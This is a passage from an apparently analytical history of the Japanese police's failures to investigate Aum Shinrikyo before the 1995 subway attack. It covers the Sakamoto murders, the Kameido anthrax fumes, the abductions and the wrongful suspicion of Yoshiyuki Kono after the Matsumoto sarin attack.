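Okazaki left Aum early in 1990 and decided to blackmail it. He returned to where members had buried the family and took photographs, including one of a utility pole near the boy's grave in Nagano. In February he telephoned Asahara and asked for money to live on. According to The Japan Times' *Okazaki tells of deals with guru, police* (1997), Asahara refused, so Okazaki posted the photograph, maps and a letter about the boy's body to the Kanagawa police and to Sakamoto's law office.

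Several days later Okazaki posted a second set of letters, giving the locations of the parents' bodies. He then rang Asahara again, and this time Asahara asked how much he wanted. Okazaki demanded 10 million yen, and Asahara paid him 8.3 million after subtracting the 1.7 million Okazaki said he already had. Okazaki then stopped the second set of letters at a Yokohama post office, so the police had directions to only one of the three graves.

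Kageyama says the police half believed the letter and searched, but snow lay on the ground and they found nothing. The lawyers still thought the family might be alive and hoped the letter was false, so they were relieved when the search failed and did not press the police to keep digging.

The police did not trace Okazaki until September 1990, seven months after he had sent the letters. He told them he had lied and that Aum had nothing to do with the disappearance. In court he explained that "the facts were too frightening". He kept meeting the detectives regularly, while also telephoning Aum to find out whether it planned to harm him. He met at least two members, Tomomitsu Niimi and Tomomasa Nakagawa, who was another of the killers. Okazaki said he was trying to learn what both sides knew and was afraid Aum would kill him.

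The denial should not have settled the matter. Okazaki was a former senior member of the group that the lawyers suspected, and he had sent a photograph of a particular utility pole in another prefecture, which he would have had little reason to do if he were inventing a story. The snow had also gone by September. Yet neither Okazaki nor Kageyama describes a thorough second search at the site, and the boy's body remained there for another five years.

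A body would have shown that the disappearance was a murder and that the writer of the letter knew the killers. Without one, the detectives had an anonymous accusation that its author had withdrawn, which would have been a weak basis for arresting Asahara. It was a better basis for a search, particularly together with the badge and the quarrel, although a judge would have had to weigh the withdrawal. No account shows that the Kanagawa police asked for a warrant.

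Okazaki's silence also supports the former prosecutor Kainaka's case for plea bargaining. The police had found a witness who could have told them who had killed the family, who had given the order and where all three bodies were. He could not tell them without admitting to a triple murder, for which he might be hanged, and the police had nothing to offer him in return.

Okazaki's fear was realistic. He gave himself up in the spring of 1995, saying he wanted to destroy Aum and believed he was in danger. A court sentenced him to death in October 1998. He pointed out that Ikuo Hayashi, one of the subway attackers, had received a life sentence after confessing and testifying. The courts replied that Okazaki had acted to protect himself and had not helped the investigators in 1990. The Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 2005, and he was hanged in 2018.

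The Tokyo police also pursued the case, according to a 2015 report by the public broadcaster NHK. They received a tip that an Aum member had taken part in the murder, and in 1991 they began investigating the group's facilities in the capital. They stopped after two months because the crime had taken place in Yokohama, outside their jurisdiction. If NHK is right, Japan's strongest police force dropped a lead that the weaker force responsible for the case had been unable to develop.

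The crime spanned five prefectures, which complicated the investigation. Asahara gave the order in Shizuoka, the family died in Kanagawa, and the killers buried the bodies in three other prefectures. The Kanagawa detectives could follow leads elsewhere, as their search in Nagano shows, but a full inquiry would have needed substantial help from other police forces.

### Did the police dislike Sakamoto's law firm?

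Some critics blame the slow start on a police grudge against Sakamoto's firm, the Yokohama Law Office, which sometimes took cases against the police. Kageyama believes that this had some psychological effect on the investigation, though he says so cautiously and lists it after the difficulty of suspecting a religious group. He also recalls that the detectives resented lawyers who brought them information and told them how to do their work.

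A more specific version of the charge concerns a wiretapping scandal. In November 1986 Yasuo Ogata, who headed the Communist Party's international department, discovered that someone was tapping his home telephone. The lawyer Yuminaka describes the case in *だから私たちは共謀罪に反対する！* ("This is why we oppose the conspiracy offence!", 2017), a casebook by a coalition of lawyers' groups. The line ran to a flat about 200 metres away, where Tokyo prosecutors found fingerprints, handwriting and other papers that identified five security officers of the Kanagawa police, the force that later investigated Sakamoto's disappearance.

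Prosecutors charged none of the officers. Ito, the prosecutor-general at the time, told what he called a "fairy tale" in his memoirs, in which punishing only junior officers would be unjust and going after their superiors would set the whole police force against the prosecutors. Ogata's family sued the state and Kanagawa Prefecture in September 1988. They won in the Tokyo District Court in 1994 and again in the High Court in 1997. The High Court found that the officers had tapped the line as part of their duties for almost ten months.

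The lawsuit was a little over a year old when the Sakamotos disappeared, and the Kanagawa police had good reason to be sensitive about left-wing lawyers. But the connection with Sakamoto's firm is unconfirmed. Yuminaka does not mention the firm in his account of the lawsuit, and Kageyama does not mention the wiretap when discussing the police's attitude.

Security police tapped Ogata's telephone, whereas criminal police ordinarily handled missing families. Both branches answered to the same prefectural headquarters, so resentment could have spread to the detectives on the Sakamoto case and affected their decisions. Nobody has produced an order, a memo or a witness to show that it did.

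Kageyama does not record how the Kanagawa police responded to the charge of hostility. The National Police Agency has denied the wiretap. Its head told a parliamentary committee in May 1987 that the police had never tapped telephones. In 2015, long after the High Court's judgment, a senior agency official repeated the denial and said the ruling had not established an organised crime by the police.

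Relations between the police and the lawyers improved with time, which is also evidence against a lasting grudge. Kageyama says the detectives came to trust his group, passed its information on smoothly and, by the end of 1994, told it they were planning to search Aum's premises. He credits this to years of steady work. The initial distrust may well have delayed the investigation somewhat in November 1989, when Hayakawa was leaving the country, but it cannot explain why the police failed to find the boy's grave after they identified the man who drew the map.

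### The long campaign and the discovery of the bodies

The lawyers met three times a week at first, and weekly from the spring of 1990. They worried that people would forget the family, so they collected signatures across Japan and delivered them to the local police station, then to the National Police Agency, inviting reporters each time. Taxis carried stickers asking for information, and an appeal appeared on milk cartons. In December 1990 they announced a reward of 20 million yen. Letters poured in, many of them from people who claimed psychic powers.

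After Aum ran candidates in the February 1990 general election, some of the media presented it as the victim of a hate campaign. That autumn the lawyers acting for Aum's victims published a pamphlet called *The Religion of Madness*, and Kageyama's group sent copies to lawyers across the country. Aum filed a criminal complaint against Kageyama and another lawyer, apparently for defamation. Kageyama ignored the prosecutors' request to come in for questioning, and they dropped the case.

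The breakthrough came only after the subway attack. As the police arrested Aum's leaders in the spring of 1995, the lawyers heard that Sakamoto was dead. They still hoped that his son, Tatsuhiko, was alive, because he had been too young to be a witness and many small children lived in Aum's communes. Child welfare officials in Yamanashi identified every child from the communes, and he was not among them.

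In September 1995, almost five years and ten months after the murders, the police found the three bodies at the places the killers had described. The boy's body was in Nagano, the prefecture that Okazaki's map had shown in February 1990.

### What Aum learned from the case

Aum's leaders were nervous enough at first that Hayakawa went abroad about his fingerprints and Asahara paid Okazaki. Over the following year they had reason to relax. The police had the badge and the map but made no arrests. The only member known to have talked had withdrawn his accusation, and the press was as interested in Aum's election campaign as in the missing family.

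Aum may also have learned from the case how to deal with accusations. It claimed that the badge was a plant and suffered no consequences, and it later used the same tactic against its neighbours at Kamikuishiki. Putting pressure on TBS had also worked. If official inaction did make Aum think it was invincible, the Sakamoto case is the most obvious example.

The sequence of later crimes only partly supports the idea that impunity in the Sakamoto case encouraged Aum to kill. Asahara called for killing outsiders in April 1990, soon after the murders but also soon after his election defeat, and Aum's next known murder was not until January 1994. If impunity did encourage the group, the effect was slow or contributed first to the weapons programme.

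In 1994 and early 1995, Aum members attacked Takimoto, the lawyer who had joined the case because of Sakamoto's disappearance; Egawa, the journalist who had brought Sakamoto his first Aum family; and Hiroyuki Nagaoka, the head of the victims' association, who led the parents Sakamoto had represented. Aum had evidently not concluded from the 1989 murders that killing its best-known critics was too risky.

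By the autumn of 1994 the police were more alert. That summer, Kanagawa officers had found a reference to sarin in an Aum newsletter. On 3 October Takimoto realised that Aum members were waiting in a car near his office. He says the police guarded him and Egawa around the clock for the next year.

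## Why did years of complaints not lead to a wider investigation?

Police and other officials received complaints about kidnapping, fumes and violence for more than five years without opening a broad inquiry into Aum. The police searched the group's premises once before 1995, in the dispute over its land at Namino.

### The Namino searches of October 1990

In May 1990 Aum bought open land in the village of Namino and started to build a commune. According to Kumamoto Prefecture, the village's roughly 2,000 residents feared that Aum members would outnumber them and take over. The village office refused to register members as residents. The prefecture declared the land sale void and told Aum to restore the site. Aum ignored this, and in August the prefecture filed a criminal complaint under the land-use and forestry laws.

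On 22 October the Kumamoto police searched Aum premises in Tokyo and four prefectures. They arrested Aum's lawyer, Yoshinobu Aoyama, and several senior members, including Kiyohide Hayakawa. These details come from Murakami and colleagues (2019), *宗教と報道に関する一考察* ("A study of religion and news reporting"), for which a team at Ibaraki University questioned 110 journalists from the Aum years. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations date convictions to the same month, but a court could hardly have tried anyone in the remaining nine days.

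The operation was large for the suspected offence, forging documents connected with the land sale. Many people assumed that the police were really looking for the Sakamoto family. Asahara told the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun that the authorities were using the Sakamoto case as a pretext for religious persecution.

The police may have hoped to solve that case, but they did not know that Hayakawa was one of the killers. Only a month earlier, detectives in Kanagawa had questioned another, Kazuaki Okazaki. It is unclear whether the two police forces compared what the men told them.

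The inquiry did not widen, partly because Aum knew the police were coming. An Aum member in the Kumamoto police had passed on information, and Aum hid its weapons equipment before the searches. Officers looking for land documents therefore had little chance of finding evidence of anything worse.

The local authorities also had the narrower aim of getting Aum out. In August 1992 the village of Namino agreed to pay Aum more than 900 million yen to leave, or about 450,000 yen for each inhabitant. That solved the village's problem, but Aum still had its commune at Kamikuishiki, in another prefecture, and now had more money.

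### Families and neighbours

Relatives had been telling the police since 1989 that Aum was kidnapping and assaulting recruits, and sometimes members of their families. One difficulty for the police was that many recruits, when found, said they wanted to stay.

In October 1989, a father went on the TV Asahi talk show *Konnichiwa 2-ji* to ask for the return of his underage son. Aum had agreed that the son would not take part, but it smuggled him into the studio dressed as a woman. The son told viewers that he wanted to follow Asahara. A detective who went to a commune to check on a missing person could expect a similar answer.

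Yasuhiro Omine, a former Tokyo detective, said in 2018 that officers had to back off whenever Aum claimed that someone had returned voluntarily. The police also had a principle of staying out of private disputes, and a quarrel between parents and children over religion looked like one. But the principle did not cover assault or confinement by force, and officers could at least have asked to speak to the recruit alone.

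An earlier scandal had made such cases look risky. In 1979 and 1980 the press accused a small religious group called the Ark of Jesus of abducting young women. Police arrested its leader, but prosecutors dropped the case, and the women returned to live with the group. Many of the journalists in the Ibaraki study cited this as a reason for caution about Aum. It presumably made the police more careful too.

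Some police directly cited religion as a reason. Masayuki Kubo, who later led the Tokyo police's murder squad, recalled that detectives could not apply for a warrant without solid evidence because a mistake would have become a constitutional issue. In a 1997 internal history of the Sakamoto investigation, the Kanagawa police blamed the delay on early mistakes and Aum's status as a religious corporation, according to Murakami and colleagues, who cite a newspaper report.

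This is stronger evidence than the victims' lawyers had, because it comes from the police themselves. It still needs some caution, since police officers explaining a failure have reason to blame an outside obstacle, and Omine and Kubo were speaking more than twenty years later. Kubo's account also suggests that religion and evidence were connected explanations, because nervousness about religion made detectives want more evidence.

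Some officers may also have feared provoking a mass suicide. A newspaper reporter who covered the National Police Agency (NPA) recalled that the police were nervous about this after the deaths of People's Temple members in 1978 and Branch Davidians in 1993. He thought a prefectural police force would not have survived causing a mass suicide.

People living near Kamikuishiki had more ordinary complaints. They told the Los Angeles Times (1995) about construction noise at all hours, bad smells, chanting over loudspeakers, reckless driving and trespassing on their grazing land. Members also photographed local people and watched those who drove past. Seiichi Takeuchi, a dairy farmer on a small committee that had openly opposed Aum since 1990, said everyone was afraid.

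Each complaint was minor and none suggested a weapons programme, but together they gave local officials reasons to visit. One Japanese critic of Aum has written that the authorities knew its buildings broke construction and fire-safety laws and did nothing, and that education and child welfare officials did not intervene to help children in the communes until after the subway attack. Officials would not have needed to prove a kidnapping to enforce rules on fire safety or schooling.

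The village would not register members as residents, so it presumably had no proper record of who lived in the communes. Such a record might have helped families looking for relatives.

### The Tokyo fumes of 1993

On 29 June 1993 five residents of Kameido, in Tokyo's Koto ward, complained to the local environmental health office about a foul smell. Officials traced it to Aum's eight-storey Tokyo headquarters. The next day they received 41 complaints, some about nausea and vomiting, and asked to inspect the building. Aum refused. Officials took air samples outside and watched the premises, but found no obvious danger to health.

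On 1 July residents reported a mist coming from the roof, and the office received 118 complaints. Officials collected some of the dark fluid running down the building and refrigerated it. The next morning Asahara gave in to the residents and agreed to clean and vacate the building. When officials got inside on 16 July, they found black stains and no equipment.

Aum members later testified that they had been trying to start an anthrax epidemic. In *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004) found no evidence that anyone caught the disease. Aum had used an animal vaccine strain that is generally harmless to healthy people.

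Nobody tested the fluid for bacteria in 1993. The local authorities agreed to a test only in November 1999, after long negotiations, and a laboratory in Arizona then identified anthrax in the one remaining sample. A similar test in July 1993 might have exposed Aum's weapons work twenty months before the subway attack, because a religious group would have had difficulty explaining why it had even a harmless strain.

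But the environmental office had no particular reason to order such a test. It was dealing with a smell, which had stopped, and the occupants had left. The police did know about the incident, and they were the ones who might have connected it with Aum's history. According to *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?*, an article in a medical journal, both the police and the media reported foul smells, brown steam and the deaths of some pets.

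Takashi Kakimi became head of the NPA's Criminal Affairs Bureau two months later. He told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not regard Aum as dangerous at the time.

### The abduction of the inn owner

The police had a much clearer crime to investigate in March 1994, when Aum members abducted an innkeeper to get his assets. His own daughter was one of the abductors. They went to his inn at Kobayashi, in Miyazaki, drugged him, drove him to Kamikuishiki and held him for about five months. His family tried to rescue him, but followers turned them away.

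*Aum leaders told to pay redress* (The Japan Times, 2000) takes this account from a ruling by the Miyazaki District Court, which ordered Asahara and two former senior members to pay the man and his family 15.8 million yen. The case was not among the thirteen for which prosecutors tried Asahara, which may be why it is less well known than the murders.

The victims' lawyers say police and prosecutors did not act because the man was with his daughter. That is a weak reason, since an adult daughter has no right to drug her father and lock him up. Lack of evidence, which explains much of the inaction in other cases, is not much of an excuse here either. In the Sakamoto case detectives had no bodies and no witness willing to talk, but this victim was alive and his relatives knew where he was.

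Sources differ on when the Miyazaki police acted. The Senate staff wrote that the police accepted a complaint in September 1994 and "charged the cult". One of the lawyers wrote that the police did not use compulsory powers until after the subway attack. Both could be right, because accepting a criminal complaint only starts the process. By September the man was probably free, so the police no longer had to rescue anyone.

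The case did eventually help draw police attention to Aum. According to Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?*, the Miyazaki police joined other forces in secret meetings at the NPA about simultaneous searches. One Tokyo police officer, whose recollections Japan's Ministry of Justice has published, knew almost nothing about Aum before the subway attack but remembered television footage of the victim taking legal action against his daughter.

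### Attacks on critics and defectors

One of the lawyers for Aum's victims later wrote that in April 1994 they had told the Kanagawa police about sermons in which Asahara spoke about sarin, and that the police did not take the report seriously. That autumn, the lawyers also told the police that Aum was using drugs in its initiations and that there had been group violence at one of its facilities.

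Aum members attacked Taro Takimoto with sarin within weeks of the April report, and attacked Shoko Egawa with a poisonous gas in September. The police guarded them both from October, which shows that somebody had recognised the danger to Aum's critics.

The protection did not extend to everyone who needed it. Three VX attacks followed in December and January, two of them in Tokyo. The first victim, in Nakano ward, had sheltered a renunciant who had escaped from Kamikuishiki and had found the renunciant a lawyer. Members next killed Tadahiro Hamaguchi, the company employee in Osaka, because Asahara had decided that he was a spy. They then attacked Hiroyuki Nagaoka in Tokyo's Minato ward.

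Japan's Ministry of Justice does not record how the police first classified these cases, but it is fairly clear that they did not treat the two in Tokyo as Aum crimes. According to the review of Kakimi's book, *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, the NPA wanted to use Tokyo's detectives against Aum but thought the group had committed no crime in the capital. The review even calls the February 1995 kidnapping of Kiyoshi Kariya Aum's first attack in Tokyo, although members had already tried to kill two people there.

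Hamaguchi's death in Osaka would have been difficult to connect with Aum, because he was not a member and had only an indirect link to the group. Nagaoka was a much more obvious target, because he led the best-known organisation of Aum's opponents and Aum members had killed or attacked other people who worked with it. Even in October 1995, the Senate staff could say only that Aum "may have attacked" an 83-year-old man with VX in December 1994. He was probably the victim in Nakano.

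### Lawsuits and pressure on the press

Aum filed more than sixty lawsuits within 18 months of its certification as a religious corporation in 1989, according to Schreiber. Some reporters who looked into the group were also physically attacked.

TV Asahi gave in to pressure from Aum early. A week after the father's appearance on *Konnichiwa 2-ji*, a former member described on the programme how followers drank a liquid containing Asahara's blood. Aum found out where the programme was hiding him, surrounded him and made him sign a retraction. Aoyama then accused the broadcaster of violating religious freedom and demanded a correction of the same length as the passages he objected to. On 31 October 1989 Asahara went on air and presented Aum's case for seventeen minutes.

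Murakami and colleagues could not find a recording of this broadcast, but they had the presenter's recollection and a book in which Aum boasted about it. The presenter said the programme did not return to the subject of Aum's recruits because Aum did not interest his viewers.

Aum also filed a criminal complaint for defamation against the editor of *Sunday Mainichi*. A local newspaper reporter told the Ibaraki researchers that his paper had generally avoided reporting on Aum for fear of protests about religious freedom. A television reporter recalled that Aum sued over everything and had a proper lawyer.

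Still, the interviews suggest that lawsuits were not the main reason for the lack of coverage. Only 8 per cent of the journalists said they had pursued the story after sensing that Aum was dangerous. Among those who had not, about a third said the story was outside their beat or not newsworthy, and 27 per cent said the police were not investigating. Another 13 per cent cited religious freedom, and only 2 per cent mentioned Aum's aggressive reactions. The journalists were recalling events from more than two decades earlier, and some may not have wanted to admit that a threat of legal action worked. But they had little reason to exaggerate how much they depended on the police.

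Reporters needed a police investigation before they could write much about Aum, but detectives worried about a public outcry if they acted too soon. More critical coverage might have made a search easier for police to defend.

The effect of Aum's lawsuits on officials is harder to measure, though one suit probably hurried the group's certification. In April 1995 the Osaka Bar Association was considering whether to discipline Aoyama for bringing baseless suits, according to *Day 21*, a chronicle of the investigation. But no known lawsuit stopped a police inquiry, and Kumamoto Prefecture had pressed its criminal complaint even though Aum was ready to go to court.

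### Why nobody put the cases together

By January 1995, the Kumamoto police had files on the Namino searches, and the Miyazaki police had the inn owner's complaint. The Kanagawa police knew the most, because they had the Sakamoto case and the lawyers' reports. There had been an unexplained death in Osaka. In Tokyo, a ward office had a sample of anthrax in its refrigerator, and two of Aum's opponents had been poisoned.

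According to Kakimi's book, the prefectural police forces worked separately and did not talk to each other. In July 1994, for example, residents in Yamanashi complained about dead vegetation near Kamikuishiki, but the NPA learned of the complaint only at the end of September, from the Kanagawa police.

Reporters at the Tokyo police headquarters paid little attention to Aum because its known crimes had taken place elsewhere. Newspapers near its communes wrote about it often, but national newspapers and broadcasters did not pick up their stories. Some local papers tried to work together but failed.

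Takaji Kunimatsu, who headed the NPA at the time of the subway attack, blamed jurisdiction. He said that only the Tokyo police, and none of the prefectural forces, could have taken on such a large group. He was probably right about their resources. But the Kumamoto police had searched Aum premises in Tokyo and Shizuoka in 1990, so the law did not confine a force to its own territory once it had a case. The Miyazaki police had at least as good a reason to go to Kamikuishiki in 1994, when an abducted man was still being held there.

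The prefectural police would have needed help, which the National Police Agency (NPA) could have arranged only if it knew about the cases and saw them as connected. Until the summer of 1994, the NPA apparently thought of Aum as a local problem.

### Did impunity embolden Aum?

Specialists told the Senate staff that official inaction made Aum feel invincible. They said it regularly snatched former members and enemies off the street without any police interference. The Los Angeles Times article *Police at First Overlooked Obvious Clues* reported that analysts similarly thought each crime made Asahara bolder. Neither source names the people who held this view, and they were looking back after the subway attack.

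The abductions support them best. Members kept the inn owner for five months in 1994 and turned his relatives away at the gate, with no immediate consequences. When members seized Kariya less than a year later, they had reason to expect the police to be slow again.

Namino is a more complicated case because the police did act there. Murakami and colleagues report that the searches are said to have interrupted Aum's weapons work for a time. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, however, Aum saw both the searches and its election defeat as repression by the state, and rapidly began to arm itself to overthrow the government. Both effects are plausible, since a search could frighten Aum's leaders into hiding equipment for a few months and also strengthen their belief that the state was their enemy.

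The Senate staff date Aum's research on chemical weapons to 1993, more than two years after the searches. Another search during that time would have carried the same risk of a leak, but it might have disrupted the weapons work again before Aum had any sarin.

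## How did police get from the Matsumoto attack to Aum?

On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in Nagano Prefecture. They had used it against Taro Takimoto the month before, but never on this scale. Within about six weeks the Nagano police had good reason to suspect Aum, but by then they had led much of the public to believe a local man was responsible.

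### The land case and the judges

Aum bought land in Matsumoto in June 1991. Residents campaigned against its plans for an office and a factory in the city, and collected 140,000 signatures. In May 1992 a lawyer for the land's former owner asked the Matsumoto branch of the Nagano District Court to cancel the sale, arguing that Aum had used a dummy company to buy it. Schreiber's source for the history of the lawsuit is the weekly *Shukan Shincho*, which reported in February 1995 that the judges in the case were among the sarin victims.

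According to the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the three judges finished hearing the case on 10 May 1994 and were due to rule on 19 July. The magazine gave the date as late June or early July, but by either account the ruling was near when Aum attacked.

Killing the judges could delay Aum's lawsuit but not win it, since other judges could take over the case. All three judges fell ill, one seriously enough to need hospital treatment. The court had still not ruled when the Senate staff visited Japan more than a year later.

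Masami Tsuchiya, Aum's chief chemist, told police after his arrest that members had first planned to attack the judges at the courthouse, but went to their residence because the judges had already gone home. He also said that Aum had used Matsumoto as a test. The Supreme Court of Japan put more weight on the test when it dismissed the appeal of a senior member who had handed over sarin for the attack. According to the court, Aum wanted to learn how lethal its sarin was, and chose the judges as a target because it considered them hostile. On this reading, the lawsuit explains Aum's choice of Matsumoto but not its use of a nerve agent.

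Outsiders did not know about the test, and the lawsuit alone looked like a weak motive. In an article he finished around the time of the subway attack, the journalist Andrew Marshall set out the evidence against Aum but doubted that it would commit mass murder over a civil case.

The sarin killed seven residents. An eighth victim, Sumiko Kono, died in August 2008 after fourteen years in a coma. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* lists 140 injured, which, like its figure for Tokyo, is probably the number of people who received state benefits. The Senate staff reported more than 500 injured, and Schreiber reported more than 600. The Supreme Court's ruling covers only four of the injured, all with grave injuries.

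### The suspicion of Yoshiyuki Kono

Sumiko's husband, Yoshiyuki Kono, was a 44-year-old company employee who lived two buildings away from the judges. He was the first person to call for help. Shortly before eleven that night he found one of his dogs dead and the other in convulsions. When he went back indoors, his wife was convulsing too. By the time the ambulance crew reached her, her heart had stopped. Kono and two of their children also went to hospital, and he stayed there for 33 days.

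In a 2001 lecture at Nagasaki University, *松本サリン事件・犯人とされた私* ("The Matsumoto sarin attack and I, the supposed culprit"), Kono described how the police had treated him. His account of what detectives told him calls for some caution, because he had every reason to be angry with them and was recalling interviews from seven years earlier. The sequence of events is more reliable because reporters witnessed much of it.

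On 28 June, the day after the attack, detectives asked Kono's son whether there were any chemicals in the house. The boy showed them a room where his father kept materials for his hobbies, photography and pottery. Some were poisonous, but Kono says most of the containers were still sealed and everything was covered in dust. That evening the police got a warrant to search the house on suspicion of murder. At about ten o'clock they told reporters that they had seized several chemicals, some of them potentially lethal. They did not yet know what the poison was, or whether the deaths were an accident or a crime.

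The speed of this search is hard to reconcile with the police's caution towards Aum. Within a day, a judge let police search a private home in a murder investigation, apparently because of some household chemicals and the position of the house. Seven deaths no doubt made the judge more willing to agree than a disappearance would have. Even so, the Kanagawa police had stronger clues in the Sakamoto case, and they might have got further in 1990 if they had asked for a warrant.

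From 29 June, newspapers and broadcasters presented Kono as the probable culprit. Many reported that he had told the ambulance crew he had made a mistake while mixing chemicals. According to Kono, the public broadcaster NHK reported this twice on the morning of 29 June, although two of the three crew members had already told its reporters that he had not said this. The third told them the same later that day, but NHK did not correct the story for almost a year.

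Other reports were also misleading. The mixing vessels that police had supposedly seized were a pickling barrel and a dog's bowl. Some "chemical stains" in the garden, which a newspaper had photographed from a helicopter, were heaps of dried weeds. Journalists also emphasized Kono's former job with a chemical company, where he had worked in sales twenty years earlier.

### Why the suspicion lasted

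Chemists could have cleared Kono within a couple of weeks, as a former instructor at the Japanese army's chemical school explains in a report published by Japan's Cabinet Office. The day after the attack, the prefecture's public health laboratory identified sarin in water from a pond. The analyst could not believe that a chemical weapon had turned up in Matsumoto and sent the sample to a national institute for a second opinion. That institute and the police laboratory also found sarin, and the authorities announced the finding a week after the attack.

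The police then showed the chemical school a list of what they had taken from Kono's house and asked whether anyone could make sarin from it. When a researcher immediately said it was impossible, the officer asked whether there was really no way. The instructor told his students that Kono was almost certainly innocent, because the culprit must have had university training in chemistry, free access to materials and a properly equipped laboratory. He was writing long afterwards, but his chemical argument did not depend on hindsight. Despite the school's advice, the police kept treating Kono as their main suspect.

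Police had some reason to start with Kōno. He had reported the attack, the plants around his house had withered, and officers had found a lot of sarin in his pond, according to *Kōno Yoshiyuki*, a profile on Nippon.com. But Aum members had released the sarin close to his house, which would explain all of this. The Senate staff report that witnesses had seen people in a vehicle releasing some kind of gas, and that investigators found traces of sarin nearby.

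The Nippon.com profile suggests that the police and the media found an accident or a lone criminal easier to believe in than an organised attack. Katsuhiko Ikeda, then head of security at the Osaka police, recalled in 2018 that police worried about bombs and guns but did not regard chemical weapons as a realistic threat. Shoichi Fujita collected his remarks and those of other former police chiefs in *オウム大量処刑にはたらいた国家意志* ("The will of the state behind the mass execution of Aum members", 2018). Press coverage also made the chemical evidence look less decisive than it was. For example, at least one academic wrongly told a newspaper that anyone with enough knowledge could make sarin from products on general sale.

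By the end of July, detectives suspected that Kono had made sarin deliberately. He left hospital on 30 July with a doctor's note limiting interviews to two hours, but the police questioned him for seven and a half hours that day and again the next. They also asked him to take a lie-detector test, and he agreed because he thought a refusal would look suspicious. The examiner asked whether he had made sarin to test its strength or to frighten people, and whether he had told his son to hide the containers.

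The police had found no equipment for making sarin. This should have counted in Kono's favour, but they seem to have decided that his son, then in his first year of high school, had got rid of it. Three detectives told the boy that his father had confessed. He did not believe them, and Kono thinks the police would have arrested him that day if the boy had given way. On 31 July a different detective spent more than forty minutes shouting at Kono to admit his guilt. The next day Kono refused to attend any more interviews.

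Kono says he remained under suspicion for so long because the police made a mistake at the start and the press magnified it, until the public began to demand an arrest. In response, he asked chemists to explain through the media why an ordinary company employee could not have made the sarin. When he heard in mid-September that the police planned to arrest him on a different charge, his supporters held a public meeting. He says officers were still promising at the end of the year to arrest him before he could eat his New Year's Eve noodles. He probably heard this from reporters, and it may exaggerate what senior officers intended.

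After Kono fell under suspicion, his family received thirty silent or abusive telephone calls on 29 June alone, followed by more than twenty threatening letters. In August, a relative of one of the dead wrote that he would come and kill Kono if he lived closer. Reporters sat outside the house for about six months, and Kono's lawyer also received abuse. Kono sued a local newspaper on 20 March 1995, the same day the subway attack made his innocence obvious. Many newspapers apologised, but the Nagano police reportedly did not apologise to him directly until 2002.

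The suspicion of Kono also slowed the investigation, though nobody can say by how much. If the sarin had come from his garden, the victims were just his neighbours, and detectives had little reason to ask who might have wanted to harm them. Otherwise the judges would have been an obvious group to look at, because they lived together in court housing and their cases were on record.

### The chemical purchases and the newsletter

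While the press was pursuing Kono, the Nagano police chief sent Takashi Kakimi, the NPA's head of criminal affairs, a report that pointed elsewhere, according to the review of Kakimi's book, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* By early August, investigators looking into the victims had found that one was a judge hearing a civil suit that involved Aum. They had also learned that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin.

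At about the same time, the Kanagawa police found a mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter. Aum had produced the newsletter before the Matsumoto attack, when few people in Japan had any reason to write about sarin. Kakimi says the NPA realised at this point how dangerous Aum was.

Each of these clues had a possible innocent explanation. Aum ran many businesses, and Asahara later claimed that it had bought its chemicals for ordinary manufacturing. The newsletter might only have reflected his sermons, in which he often claimed that enemies were attacking him with gas. In April 1994, for example, he told followers that aircraft were spraying him wherever he went. It is much harder to find one innocent explanation for why a group that had been writing about sarin had also bought the materials for it, and why a judge in its own lawsuit was among the victims.

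Akihiko Misawa, a police reporter at the Yomiuri Shimbun, dated the discovery of the purchases slightly earlier. According to Schreiber, he credited the Nagano police with tracing them to an Aum front company within a month of the attack, or by about 27 July. Schreiber adds that the police were being heavily criticized for seeming slow to act. Misawa's information presumably came from the police, who had an interest in showing that they had worked quickly.

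Kakimi has the better evidence for what the NPA knew because he drew on its investigation records. He also had less reason to flatter the agency. In The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), he admitted feeling responsible for its indecision over a search, and an early date for its suspicions makes that indecision look worse.

The two dates are only a week or two apart, and both could be right. Nagano detectives may have traced the purchases in late July, and their chief may have told the NPA in early August. The Cabinet Office report mentions detailed work on the chemicals' sales routes in the autumn, at the time of the soil test, which also fits an early lead followed by months of checking.

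The exact date matters most for judging how police treated Kono. If Misawa is right, the Nagano police already knew that an Aum company had bought the chemicals when one of their detectives shouted at Kono in an interview on 31 July. Even by Kakimi's dates, they found out within days of that interview, and they did not publicly clear him.

Some Tokyo officers also suspected Aum. Kazuo Kaneko, who led the MPD's main homicide division, began to follow the trail from sarin to Aum after the Matsumoto attack. He told a newspaper in 2018 that he did so quietly because the case was outside his jurisdiction.

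Another part of the MPD prepared for a chemical attack without a particular culprit in mind. After the Matsumoto attack, its security chiefs ordered equipment in case of a similar attack in Tokyo, according to an officer whose recollections Japan's Ministry of Justice has published. The manufacturer delivered 64 protective suits on 18 March 1995, two days before the subway attack.

### The July fumes and the soil test

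The most useful lead came from Yamanashi and predated the report about the purchases. On 9 July, twelve days after the Matsumoto attack, a strong smell spread across the dairy farms around the Kamikuishiki compound, and residents said it had killed plants. Police went to the compound, but Aum refused to let them in. The Senate staff write that the police did not pursue the matter further.

Plants had also withered in Matsumoto, where the authorities had announced a few days earlier that the poison was sarin. A detective who knew about both places might have seen the resemblance. But the Yamanashi police were dealing with a complaint about a smell, one of many complaints about Aum, and nobody in Nagano seems to have heard of it.

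Aum's leaders appear to have taken the visit more seriously than the police did. The smell probably came from an accidental sarin leak, and the Senate staff mention a suggestion that Aum then took apart the truck it had used in Matsumoto for fear the police would find it. They also mention a theory, plausible but presented as conjecture, that without the truck Aum had to use a cruder method in Tokyo. If that is right, the police visit limited what Aum could do later, even though it was unsuccessful.

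The NPA finally heard about the fumes at the end of September and acted fairly quickly, ordering the Nagano and Yamanashi forces on 7 October to collect soil together. According to Schreiber, a Nagano detective went to the area disguised as a hiker picking wild vegetables. The Cabinet Office report describes the samples as soil from a stream beside Satyam No. 7, the building that contained Aum's chemical plant.

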